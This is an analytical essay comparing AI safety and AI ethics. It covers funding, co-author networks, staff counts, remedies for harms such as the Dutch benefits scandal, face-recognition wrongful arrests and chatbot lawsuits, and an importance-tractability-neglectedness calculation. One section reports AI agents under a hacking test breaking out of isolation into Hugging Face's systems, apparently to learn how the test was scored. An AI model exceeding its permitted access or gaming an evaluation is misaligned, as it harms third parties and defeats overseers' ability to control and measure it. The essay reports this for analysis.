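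Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of links that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total. Of every 1,000 links, these percentages imply that about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two.

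If these authors had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half of the links would still have stayed within one field. The measured share is far higher, partly because a joint safety paper counts towards a safety label for both co-authors. If each has only one other paper, the joint paper may supply half the evidence for each label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which does not correct for this.

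Half of the 4,564 authors also had mixed scores. The three percentages fit a network with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these authors out or assigned each to the nearer field. Either way, the headline figure makes the fields look more separate than their authors' vocabulary does.

The links between AI safety and AI ethics depend heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when the authors' field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

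The fields are not far apart in the network either. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five links of each other. That is lower than the 21.5% expected if authors were labeled at random, but higher than the 15.0% that Roytburg and Miller found for pairs of ethics authors.

A funder that supports only one field should therefore expect little of its money to reach the other through joint projects. If it wants an interpretability grant to also help rejected loan applicants, it would probably have to pay an ethics researcher to join the project. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks and doctoral programmes that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose shared tests, such as one in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its restrictions and treat different groups fairly.

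Grants like these could be cheap because so few people do the work now, although the study does not test whether money would bring more researchers together. High homophily is also not evidence that either field is short of money, since researchers in two well-funded fields could work just as separately.

### The problems they share and the ones they don't

The two fields overlap more in subject than in co-authorship. For the literature map by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of the two read the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three ways of reducing them. The map has nearly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers because of how the two researchers collected them, so the counts do not show that the fields are the same size.

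Many of the shared problems look different from each side:

| Shared problem | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can explain | Explanations that affected people can act on | Ways to monitor and control a model |
| Data that change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it still performs well |
| Where training data come from | Accountability, copyright and illegal content | What the model memorises and what abilities it gains |
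| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Human values | How to learn what different people value | How to make a system's goals match human preferences |

Suppose a hospital buys software that a company trained on patients in another city. A safety researcher would measure how much the software's accuracy drops with the new patients, and an ethics researcher would check whether it drops more for some groups than for others. Both need the same records and could easily work together, but a grant for the first question would not automatically pay for the second.

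Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. AI ethics papers cover software that manages workers, environmental damage that harms some people more than others, and automated decisions that people have no way to challenge. AI safety papers cover systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reach their answers. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in their research, which safety researchers almost never do.

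If one field lost its funding, the other would probably continue some of the work on opaque models and unreliable tests, but it would be much less likely to take over research on workplace software or self-improving systems.

### How many people work in each field

According to an estimate from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author listed organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The estimate for 2022 was 400 people.

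This count covers people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses university researchers who do similar work under another name, and several Chinese groups. But it also counts Apart Research twice, and it includes AI Now and 50 people at the EU AI Office, although much of their work concerns present harms. It lists 25 staff at a Cambridge research centre, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

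In a later count that covered only companies, the London firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* In the same column, published in March 2026 as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) described the imbalance between safety staff and spending on more powerful systems as disturbing.

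Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It defined safety broadly to include security and work to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, and counted temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Three of the companies called the result too low but would not give their own numbers. Anthropic said all its key teams work on safety and that the estimate of 119 people there "materially understates" the true number, Mint reports.

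The 2025 estimate included only about 105 people at these companies. Using Glass.ai's figure of 373 instead would raise the total to nearly 1,400, but would mix two definitions of safety. The number of potential recruits is also growing quickly. AI safety training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier, though graduates may not find jobs in the field.

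There seems to be no comparable count for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community but have not done the same for AI ethics. Counting people in AI ethics would also be harder. A philosopher may teach AI ethics for one term a year, and a civil liberties lawyer may take two cases about face recognition and twenty about something else. Neither works for an "AI ethics organisation", so a list like the one for AI safety would miss both.

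Author counts are only a rough measure of how many people work in each field. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 purely safety authors, 7,264 purely ethics authors and 3,792 with mixed scores. About 78% of these authors had only one paper in the collection, so most probably do not work on either subject full time. The claim that only about a thousand people work on AI safety may be right, but it does not show that more people work on AI ethics.

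### What conference papers leave out

In six years of AI conference papers, Silva found 949 ethics papers mainly about privacy, but only 27 about surveillance and policing and 18 about anti-discrimination and rights law. Probably more people study police use of AI than these counts suggest, and much of their work likely appears outside AI conferences. Lawyers mostly publish in law reviews, and many social scientists write books and journal articles.

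Harms work is even harder to measure by counting papers. A lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, a newspaper investigation and a union's campaign against monitoring software may do more for the people affected than a conference paper, but none of them is counted. The number of ethics papers could even fall while harms work grew, if researchers left universities to join campaign groups.

A lot of AI safety work, including companies' tests for dangerous abilities, also appears outside conferences. This probably partly explains why Silva found only 11 papers on such tests. As a result, much of the evidence about catastrophic risk has never been through peer review. Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who took 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers from laboratories and individual researchers, left out blog posts.

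The omissions affect both fields, and nobody knows which they affect more. Anyone comparing the fields' total output would have to decide how many court cases equal one technical report, and there is no sensible way to do that.

Counts of papers and staff can show whether a field is neglected in absolute terms, at least for the kinds of work they cover. AI safety and AI ethics each had about 6% of the papers at the leading conferences in 2025, so neither field is tiny there, but the topics of control and anti-discrimination law are. The counts cannot show whether 1,100 people are too few for the stakes, or what another researcher would achieve. Two papers on control in six years could mean that easy discoveries are waiting, that the work appears elsewhere, or that researchers have not found a good way to begin.

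## Whether a widely known harm is therefore well funded and fixed

Counts of grants, staff and papers leave one premise untested, that somebody deals with the harms everybody can see. For publicity to lead to a solution, four things have to happen:

1. The public or the authorities learn of the harm.
2. Somebody pays people to work on it.
3. Their work leads to rules or lawsuits.
4. The victims get a remedy and the harm stops.

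A widely known harm can remain unfixed even when each step toward a remedy usually succeeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of known harms attract paid work, 70% of those lead to a rule or a lawsuit, and 70% of those end in a remedy. Only about 34% of known harms would then be remedied.

### Where the steps fail

Learning of a harm usually takes much less time and money than working on it. A reporter can describe a biased hiring tool in a week, but a lawyer may need years, and the company's records, to prove that the tool rejected a particular applicant. If the applicant lost one job offer, the damages may not cover the lawyer's fee.

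Harms are harder to regulate or remedy when they are profitable. Suppose a feature earns a company $50 million a year and injures some of its users, and a lawsuit over it ends after three years with a $20 million payment. The company has earned $150 million by then, so it gains by keeping the feature and fighting the suit, even if it expects to lose. It can pay lobbyists and law firms out of the same revenue, while its critics may depend on donations. A new rule changes this calculation only if somebody enforces it and the penalty exceeds the profit. The company can also settle privately, so other victims never learn what it paid.

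Publicity can also stop a harm that nobody has funded work on. A company that fears losing customers may withdraw the feature responsible before any court orders it to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority's false fraud accusations, which relied on AI risk profiles, are probably Europe's best-known case of harm from automated decisions. The software was only part of the cause. According to Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, officials reclaimed the full benefit over small mistakes, and objecting was almost pointless. A fairer risk profile would have spread the suspicion more evenly but left those rules in place. Brauner and Chan write that the people most affected by welfare systems had little say in automating them.

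The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for parents in court, the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for answers, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published their findings. The state paid the ombudsman and the politicians, and the news organisations paid their reporters. The exposure therefore depended mostly on ordinary democratic institutions, whose budgets would not appear in a list of AI ethics grants.

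The cabinet acknowledged the scandal by resigning in January 2021, but one mother's employer went on handing over part of her wages until 2022. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes her case. The authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It began seizing her wages in 2017, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost two homes because of the debts, which the state did not dispute. The state accepted liability towards her in 2024, and she eventually received €197,092 in compensation, all of which she said went on debts.

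By February 2026 the government had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 people who had applied for compensation. It recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to a notice on the Dutch government's website, Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each victim received at least €30,000, help with debts and free legal aid. The average payment was more than €40,000, so the total is probably above €1.7 billion, about 125 times what the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020.

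Compensation pays for past decisions and does not fund anyone to examine the next risk profile. Counting it makes the harm look extremely well funded, even when a country spent very little on detecting the harm before spending billions to repair it.

The repair was also unfinished. In February, about 7,400 parents were still objecting to their assessments. By March, around 19,000 had applied for additional damages, for losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. In September, the foundation that runs one of the faster routes was handling about 300 claims a month. It needed to handle at least 675 a month for every eligible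 parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state secretary set up a task force to speed up the route. The following month, the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking (2026), *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

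Recognising victims too generously may have caused some of the delay. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. They also said that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. If they are right, at least €600 million went to people the scandal had not harmed, while real victims waited longer. Joop, by contrast, complains that fixed sums are far too small for someone who lived with the consequences for sixteen years. Flat payments can cause both problems, because they are quick to calculate but ignore how much each person lost.

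Compensation for children has also fallen short. The mother's three children had received €6,000 to €8,000 each under a special scheme. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to them as well, because officials could foresee that the whole family would suffer but paid too little attention to the children's interests. The judges considered the family's case exceptional, so other children would have to prove their own cases. On 3 December members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

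### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

In the United States, individual victims have had to pursue remedies one lawsuit at a time:

| Person arrested | Arrest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Michigan | January 2020 | $300,000 settlement, June 2024 |
| Kylese Perryman, Minnesota | 2021 | Settlement, sum not given |
| Jason Killinger, Nevada | September 2023 | Lawsuit in progress, April 2026 |
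| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, November 2026 |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | July 2025 | Lawsuit for $10 million, September 2026 |

Williams's case was the first of its kind to become public, when The New York Times reported it in June 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is funded largely by donations and membership fees, helped represent him. He waited more than four years for a remedy. Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a facial recognition match alone. Perryman spent five days in jail and 30 on home monitoring, and prosecutors took 52 days to drop the charges. Bloomington agreed to pay him and to change how it alerts other agencies about suspects, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*.

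Lipps's case shows how little such promises protect people elsewhere. Police arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. The local broadcaster WDAY obtained the court documents, and strangers gave her $72,000 through an online appeal, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). In March 2026 the police admitted mistakes but declined to apologise. She is seeking $10 million, according to The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026).

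In the Tennessee woman's case, rules existed before the harm. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her complaint cites policies of West Fargo's police and the state of North Dakota that forbid officers to rely on a facial recognition match alone. West Fargo's police ran the search and got the match, but decided not to seek charges because nothing else supported it. A Fargo detective then allegedly used the match to get a warrant. The police department in Osorio's case also had a policy that treated matches only as leads. A new rule would have added little in either place unless someone checked whether officers followed it.

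Clearview AI, which supplied the software used in Lipps's case, has not had to pay. Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and the detective, so Fargo may owe the damages if she wins. Companies that sell such software warn customers to confirm every match with other evidence, which makes it easier to blame the police for an error. Clearview settled an earlier ACLU lawsuit by agreeing to bar most private organisations from its database, but police forces could still use it. In 2025 the US immigration agency agreed to contracts with Clearview worth at least $3.6 million, fifty times what Lipps's supporters had raised for her.

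The number of wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches is uncertain. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, knows of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. An ACLU lawyer quoted there says police sometimes deliberately keep no record of using AI. Defendants who never learn that police used the software cannot complain about it, so the total may be higher.

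Killinger's lawsuit suggests that the real number of wrongful arrests could be far higher than the known number. A casino's system in Reno matched him to a man who had been banned for falling asleep there. Killinger's driving licence showed a different name, but a police officer arrested him anyway. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the lawsuit alleges that the department made thousands of unlawful arrests of this kind and had no policy on the technology. Not necessarily all of those arrests were of the wrong person, since an arrest without enough evidence is unlawful even if the match is correct. Still, the practice may be routine, and the public may know little about it beyond a dozen well-publicised errors.

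The strongest sign of progress came in November 2026, when the federal judge in Osorio's case wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to give the detective immunity at that stage. But Osorio has yet to win his case, and other judges may follow the reasoning but do not have to, so nearly seven years after Williams's arrest, an innocent person's protection still depends largely on which detective receives the match.

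### Chatbots and children

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in early 2024 after developing a deep relationship with the app's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the company had too few safeguards and did not respond properly when Sewell talked about harming himself. The defendants agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

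Garcia therefore did much to expose the harm herself. The same lawyer, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented the plaintiffs in all five cases. American injury lawyers commonly take a share of what the client wins instead of charging by the hour, so a family can often sue without a grant. This arrangement suits a death for which a rich defendant may owe millions, but it doesn't help a person rejected by software for a part-time job. Loi and colleagues worry that research on existential risk leaves too little money for harms such as emotional manipulation by chatbots, but donors' priorities matter less where lawyers can expect large fees.

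Under pressure, and before any settlement, Character.AI said in autumn 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. California also passed laws that year to make chatbots safer, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), the lawsuits increased lawmakers' scrutiny. The ban came about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, a much shorter wait than for a remedy in Detroit or the Netherlands.

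Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8–9 million a month and blamed legal costs and the price of computing power and skilled staff. Google had rehired the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a $2.7 billion deal weeks before Garcia sued (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Character.AI had only preliminary settlements with the five families (CNA, *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). Forty state attorneys general asked the court to protect children's chat records and make sure that a buyer would improve safety.

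Little of Character.ai's remaining value was available to people with claims against it. Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, but offered only $20 million for a licence to the technology, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. A new company is to buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The two deals would bring in $44.7 million for all the creditors, about as much as the company loses in five months. The judge has not approved the legal releases that Disney and the former employees negotiated, so some claims against them may survive. The five families are in a better position than someone who sues only the bankrupt company, because Google also took part in the settlements and can certainly pay.

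In early December 2026 the sales still needed a judge's approval, the terms of the families' settlements remained undisclosed, and the states had not announced a settlement of their own claims. The app will continue under the new owner, which will not get the accounts or data of users under 18.

OpenAI, a much larger company, faces similar allegations. On 14 October eight states sued it, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when, they allege, ChatGPT had encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also reports four new private lawsuits from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which had already brought a dozen. One of the four concerns a 15-year-old's death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). None of these claims has been tried yet, but with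 so many lawsuits it is hard to say that lawyers are neglecting harm to young chatbot users.

### How much acknowledgement is worth

All three harms attracted help, which supports the original premise. Dutch parents received well over a billion euros, Detroit changed its policy, and Character.AI barred minors from its main product. If nobody had known about these harms, the victims would probably have received nothing. Visibility is therefore some evidence that a problem is less neglected, which is all that Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety funding, claims.

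Famous cases are also an unreliable sample and could mislead in either direction. A harm that a company corrects within a week never becomes a long scandal, so well-known cases may make institutions look slower than they usually are. But most people hurt by automated decisions never get help from a reporter, a lawyer or a parliamentary inquiry, so the famous victims may have done unusually well.

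Most of the help also went to repair. To tell whether company abuses are neglected, one has to look separately at the funding for exposing a harm, enforcing the rules against it and compensating its victims.

### The same inference applied to catastrophic risk

If acknowledgement were enough to end neglect, catastrophic risk would no longer be neglected either. By September 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government to pace the technology's growth (Bloomberg, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to pace tech growth*, July 2026). That is about as many people as were estimated to work full-time on AI safety a year earlier. Catastrophic risk also receives attention at a level that few wrongful arrests do. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated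 Press reported that the heads of AI firms had told the council AI could be a risk to all.

Catastrophic risk gets money as well as attention, since private donors give more to AI safety than to AI ethics. Someone who says that wrongful arrests are not neglected because newspapers report them should, by the same reasoning, say that catastrophic risk is not neglected, since it has come before the Security Council and has rich donors.

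One objection to that conclusion is that speeches about catastrophic risk don't solve the problem. This is true, but advocates for present harms say the same about newspaper coverage of wrongful arrests. Anyone who accepts the argument in one case should accept it in the other.

The best reply is that nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Without the prospect of damages, the same publicity may lead to much less action, and warnings may go on for years without costing anyone money. A court can order a city to pay Lipps afterwards, however inadequately, but nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. It would have to be prevented, and in all three cases above, institutions acted mainly after the harm.

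This reply justifies treating the two kinds of danger differently, but it may prove less than its supporters want. The right to sue does little for people whose losses are small, whose defendant is bankrupt or who never learn that software was involved. AI safety also has donors, who can pay for prevention directly, while lawsuits over present harms encourage it only indirectly. But donors cannot force a company to follow their advice, so the reply supports binding rules on catastrophic risk more strongly than it supports more research grants.

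Acknowledging a harm can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Loi and colleagues object that many warnings about superintelligence present its arrival as inevitable, which shifts the debate from whether to build it to how to align it. A company head who accepts such a warning can fund alignment research and keep building. The objection applies less to "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories want the government to influence how fast the technology develops.

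### The intrusion into Hugging Face

One incident in July 2026 belongs on both sides of this comparison. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It had meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

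This was quite an ordinary company failure, in which one firm ran a test without adequate containment and another suffered a break-in. Like the wrongful arrests, it had an identifiable victim and a defendant. The agents also showed the kind of behaviour AI safety researchers had warned about, pursuing a goal in a way their developer had not authorised and reaching systems outside the test. The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the exercise called for hacking and people found and stopped the intrusion.

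According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite its admissions about the incident alongside their allegations about children, and accuse it of breaking a promise of computing power for safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Its taxpayers are therefore paying for one lawsuit about both chatbot harm to children and the control of AI agents, and the cost could reasonably be counted under either AI ethics or AI safety.

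## What one more dollar does in each field

A donor choosing between AI safety and AI ethics needs to know what the next dollar would achieve in each, which depends only partly on the field's budget. Effective altruists usually estimate this with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at the project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours turned his version into a scoring system.

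### Three factors that multiply

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and each has its own unit.

| Factor | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, or scale | How much good would solving the problem do? | Good done per percent of the problem solved |
| Tractability, or solvability | How much of the problem would more resources solve? | Percent solved per percent increase in resources |
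| Neglectedness | How big an increase is one more dollar? | Percent increase in resources per extra dollar |

When you multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem would save 10,000 lives, so solving 1% of it would save 100. Donors spend $1 million a year on it, and 1% more money would solve another 0.1% of it. An extra $10,000 would therefore save ten lives, or one life per $1,000.

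The multiplication works for every problem because the terms cancel by definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that, for the same reason, the multiplication by itself provides no information about how future work will go.

In this framework, neglectedness depends only on how much people already spend. Cotton-Barratt (2016) prefers the word "uncrowdedness", because some people call a cause neglected when they mean that it deserves more money. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth*, for example, defines neglectedness as whether a cause gets "adequate attention and resources". Judging what is adequate requires judging importance and tractability, so a donor who uses that definition and then multiplies by those two factors risks counting them twice.

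### Why the next dollar usually does less

The usual assumption is that every doubling of spending solves the same share of a problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve as much as going from $512 million to $1,024 million, although the second step costs 512 times as much.

In symbols, the share of the problem solved is t × ln(F) + c. F is spending, ln is the natural logarithm, t is tractability and c is a constant. If S is the good done by solving the whole problem, the total good done is S times that share. The slope of ln(F) is 1/F, so one more dollar adds:

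S × t / F

If spending doubles while S and t stay the same, the next dollar does half as much.

Returns decline because early arrivals take the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt says that in AI safety, writing the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than writing the 101st would.

A logarithm fits diminishing returns when the costs of useful projects vary enormously, but returns could also diminish in other ways. A field might have ten projects that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Donors who start with the cheapest would have finished ten projects after spending $10 million, 20 after $110 million and 30 after $1.11 billion. Total spending has to grow roughly tenfold for each further ten projects.

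There is some evidence that returns are logarithmic. In a separate post on research funding, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen only steadily despite exponential growth in resources. But Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to various fields and found that their number grew logarithmically with the total number of contributors only in mature fields. AI safety and AI ethics are both young, and in young fields Wagner-Döbler found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total, which is a slower decline in returns.

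### The worked example

Private donors gave AI safety about $0.57 billion in 2025, and funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. If S and t stay the same and funders carry out those plans, an additional dollar would achieve about 31% as much as it did in 2025 (0.57/1.85). The field as a whole would still achieve more than it did in 2025.

Nobody has a complete total for harms work, so suppose, for illustration, that it has $0.15 billion a year. Safety's planned budget is 12.3 times as large, so the next dollar does more in safety than in harms work only if safety's S × t is more than 12.3 times that of harms work.

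The table shows how large safety's advantage in S × t must be under other assumptions. All the figures for harms work are illustrative.

| AI safety spending | Harms work $0.05bn | Harms work $0.15bn | Harms work $0.5bn | Harms work $2bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.57bn (2025) | 11 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| $0.61bn (2026 grants recorded by November) | 12 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| $1.85bn (plans for 2026) | 37 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

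Someone who thinks safety's S × t is a thousand times larger than ethics's will prefer safety in every cell. If they think it is five times larger, their preference will depend on the budgets, so they have good reason to care whether the planned grants arrive.

The 31% is uncertain. Based on the incomplete count of grants recorded by November 2026, the next dollar still does about 93% as much as in 2025. With square-root returns, the full $1.85 billion would reduce the next dollar's value to about 55% of its 2025 value. The result also depends on whether F is one year's spending or everything spent so far, since old research remains useful. If donors had spent $3 billion before 2026, for instance, another $1.85 billion would reduce the next dollar's value to 62%. In all these cases the next dollar does less than before, but the loss may be small.

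A 12-fold advantage in S × t would only make the two fields equal. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. By that standard, safety's S × t would have to be about 1,200 times that of ethics for a donor to be reasonably confident in preferring safety at these budgets.

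The formula can also suggest how to divide a whole budget. The budget does the most good when the next dollar would do equal good in either field. Under logarithmic returns, that means dividing it in proportion to S × t. Harms work should get $500 million of a combined $2 billion if safety's S × t is three times larger, but only about $20 million if it is 100 times larger. Cotton-Barratt similarly distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from where an individual should add money now. A donor can consistently believe that AI safety deserves the larger budget and still give the next dollar to harms work.

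### How the stakes change the ranking

For AI safety, S depends on the probability of a catastrophe and on whose lives are counted. If only people now alive are counted, S is the probability of extinction multiplied by eight billion lives. The next table keeps the budgets at $1.85 billion and $0.15 billion. It shows how large present harms would have to be, in equivalent deaths over the same period, for the next dollar spent on reducing them to do as much good as the next dollar spent on AI safety.

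| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Break-even if both fields are equally tractable | Break-even if safety is 100 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 32 million | 320,000 |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 65,000 | 650 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 650 | 6 |

The first two probabilities are the median AI researcher's answer and the superforecasters' average. Both make the stakes look somewhat too high here, because the researchers' answer also covered disasters comparable to extinction, and the superforecasters' covered the period to 2100, by which time many people alive today will have died of other causes.

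Most present harms are not deaths, so comparing them with deaths requires an exchange rate. 80,000 Hours treats two lives as equal to 100 years of healthy life. At that rate, if each of the 43,000 recognised victims of the Dutch benefits scandal lost the equivalent of one healthy year, the scandal would be as bad as 860 deaths. If the chance of extinction is 0.38% and the two problems are equally tractable, there would have to be about 2,900 scandals of that size for work on present harms to be the better choice. If safety is 100 times less tractable, 29 would be enough, which is easy to imagine worldwide over several decades.

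That factor of 100 is well within the range people use. 80,000 Hours' scale for tractability runs from problems where doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem to those where it would solve all of it, a 10,000-fold range. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. People who count only those alive today can therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about how much good the next dollar would do.

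Counting future people can matter more than every other factor in the comparison. If extinction also prevented a million later generations of eight billion people each, even a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean eight billion expected lives lost. An extra dollar would then do more good in safety than in ethics, even if safety were 100 times less tractable, unless present harms were as bad as 6.5 million deaths.

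However, this assumes that humanity would survive all those later centuries if it got through this one. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect only about ten more centuries, which makes the future's contribution to S far smaller. Gesink's *Replace neglectedness* (2023) argues that reducing existential risks lengthens the expected future, which makes preventing the remaining risks more valuable. Cutting the risk per century from 20% to 10% adds about five expected centuries, while cutting it from 10% to 5% adds about ten. Returns could then rise as the field grows, unless each further reduction gets harder fast enough to cancel the effect. A donor who counts only people now alive has no such reason to expect rising returns.

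### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A calculation of expected value can justify almost anything if the stakes have no limit. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a trillion trillion lives by magic. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, the expected benefit is a trillion lives. A donor who always followed this method would give everything to whoever described the largest possible future. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets "fanaticism", and most people consider it a sign that the method has gone wrong.

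Supporters of AI safety reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or a vast future. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one in 260, and engineers routinely prepare for smaller risks.

A critic can answer that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe. Suppose another $1.85 billion would remove 1% of a 0.38% risk. A $1 million gift would then lower the risk by about one in 50 million, which amounts to about 160 expected lives saved among people now alive, or roughly $6,000 per life. A voter also has a small chance of deciding an election, and few people think voting is irrational for that reason. The weak point is the 1%, which I assumed and nobody has measured. If the true figure is 0.01%, each expected life saved costs about $600,000.

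80,000 Hours tries to limit the problem by assuming at first that a project is not very effective and changing its view only as far as the evidence justifies. It also doubts that some problems are really 10,000 times better to work on than others, even when its own scores imply it. This is sensible, but it means that conclusions about the most extreme cases depend heavily on judgement, not just the formula.

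### When a small budget is a bad guide

A field may be small because its problem is hopeless. Almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, and Cotton-Barratt points out that although success would be fantastic, extra money would achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. One bad reason is caring less about the people affected. Longtermists say this happens to future generations, and critics of AI companies say it happens to people who are poor or face discrimination.

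If well-informed donors always gave where the next dollar would do the most good, large and small causes would end up offering the same return, so a cause's size would also not indicate the value of more funding. Open Philanthropy tried to equalise returns in this way across its work on global health and wellbeing. Few donors choose between AI safety and harms work, though, so the gap between those budgets probably has more to do with who has money and what they value than with any careful comparison of returns. Within AI safety, a small budget is weaker evidence that another dollar would do more good, because one funder supplied 72% of the 2025 money and could compare many of the options.

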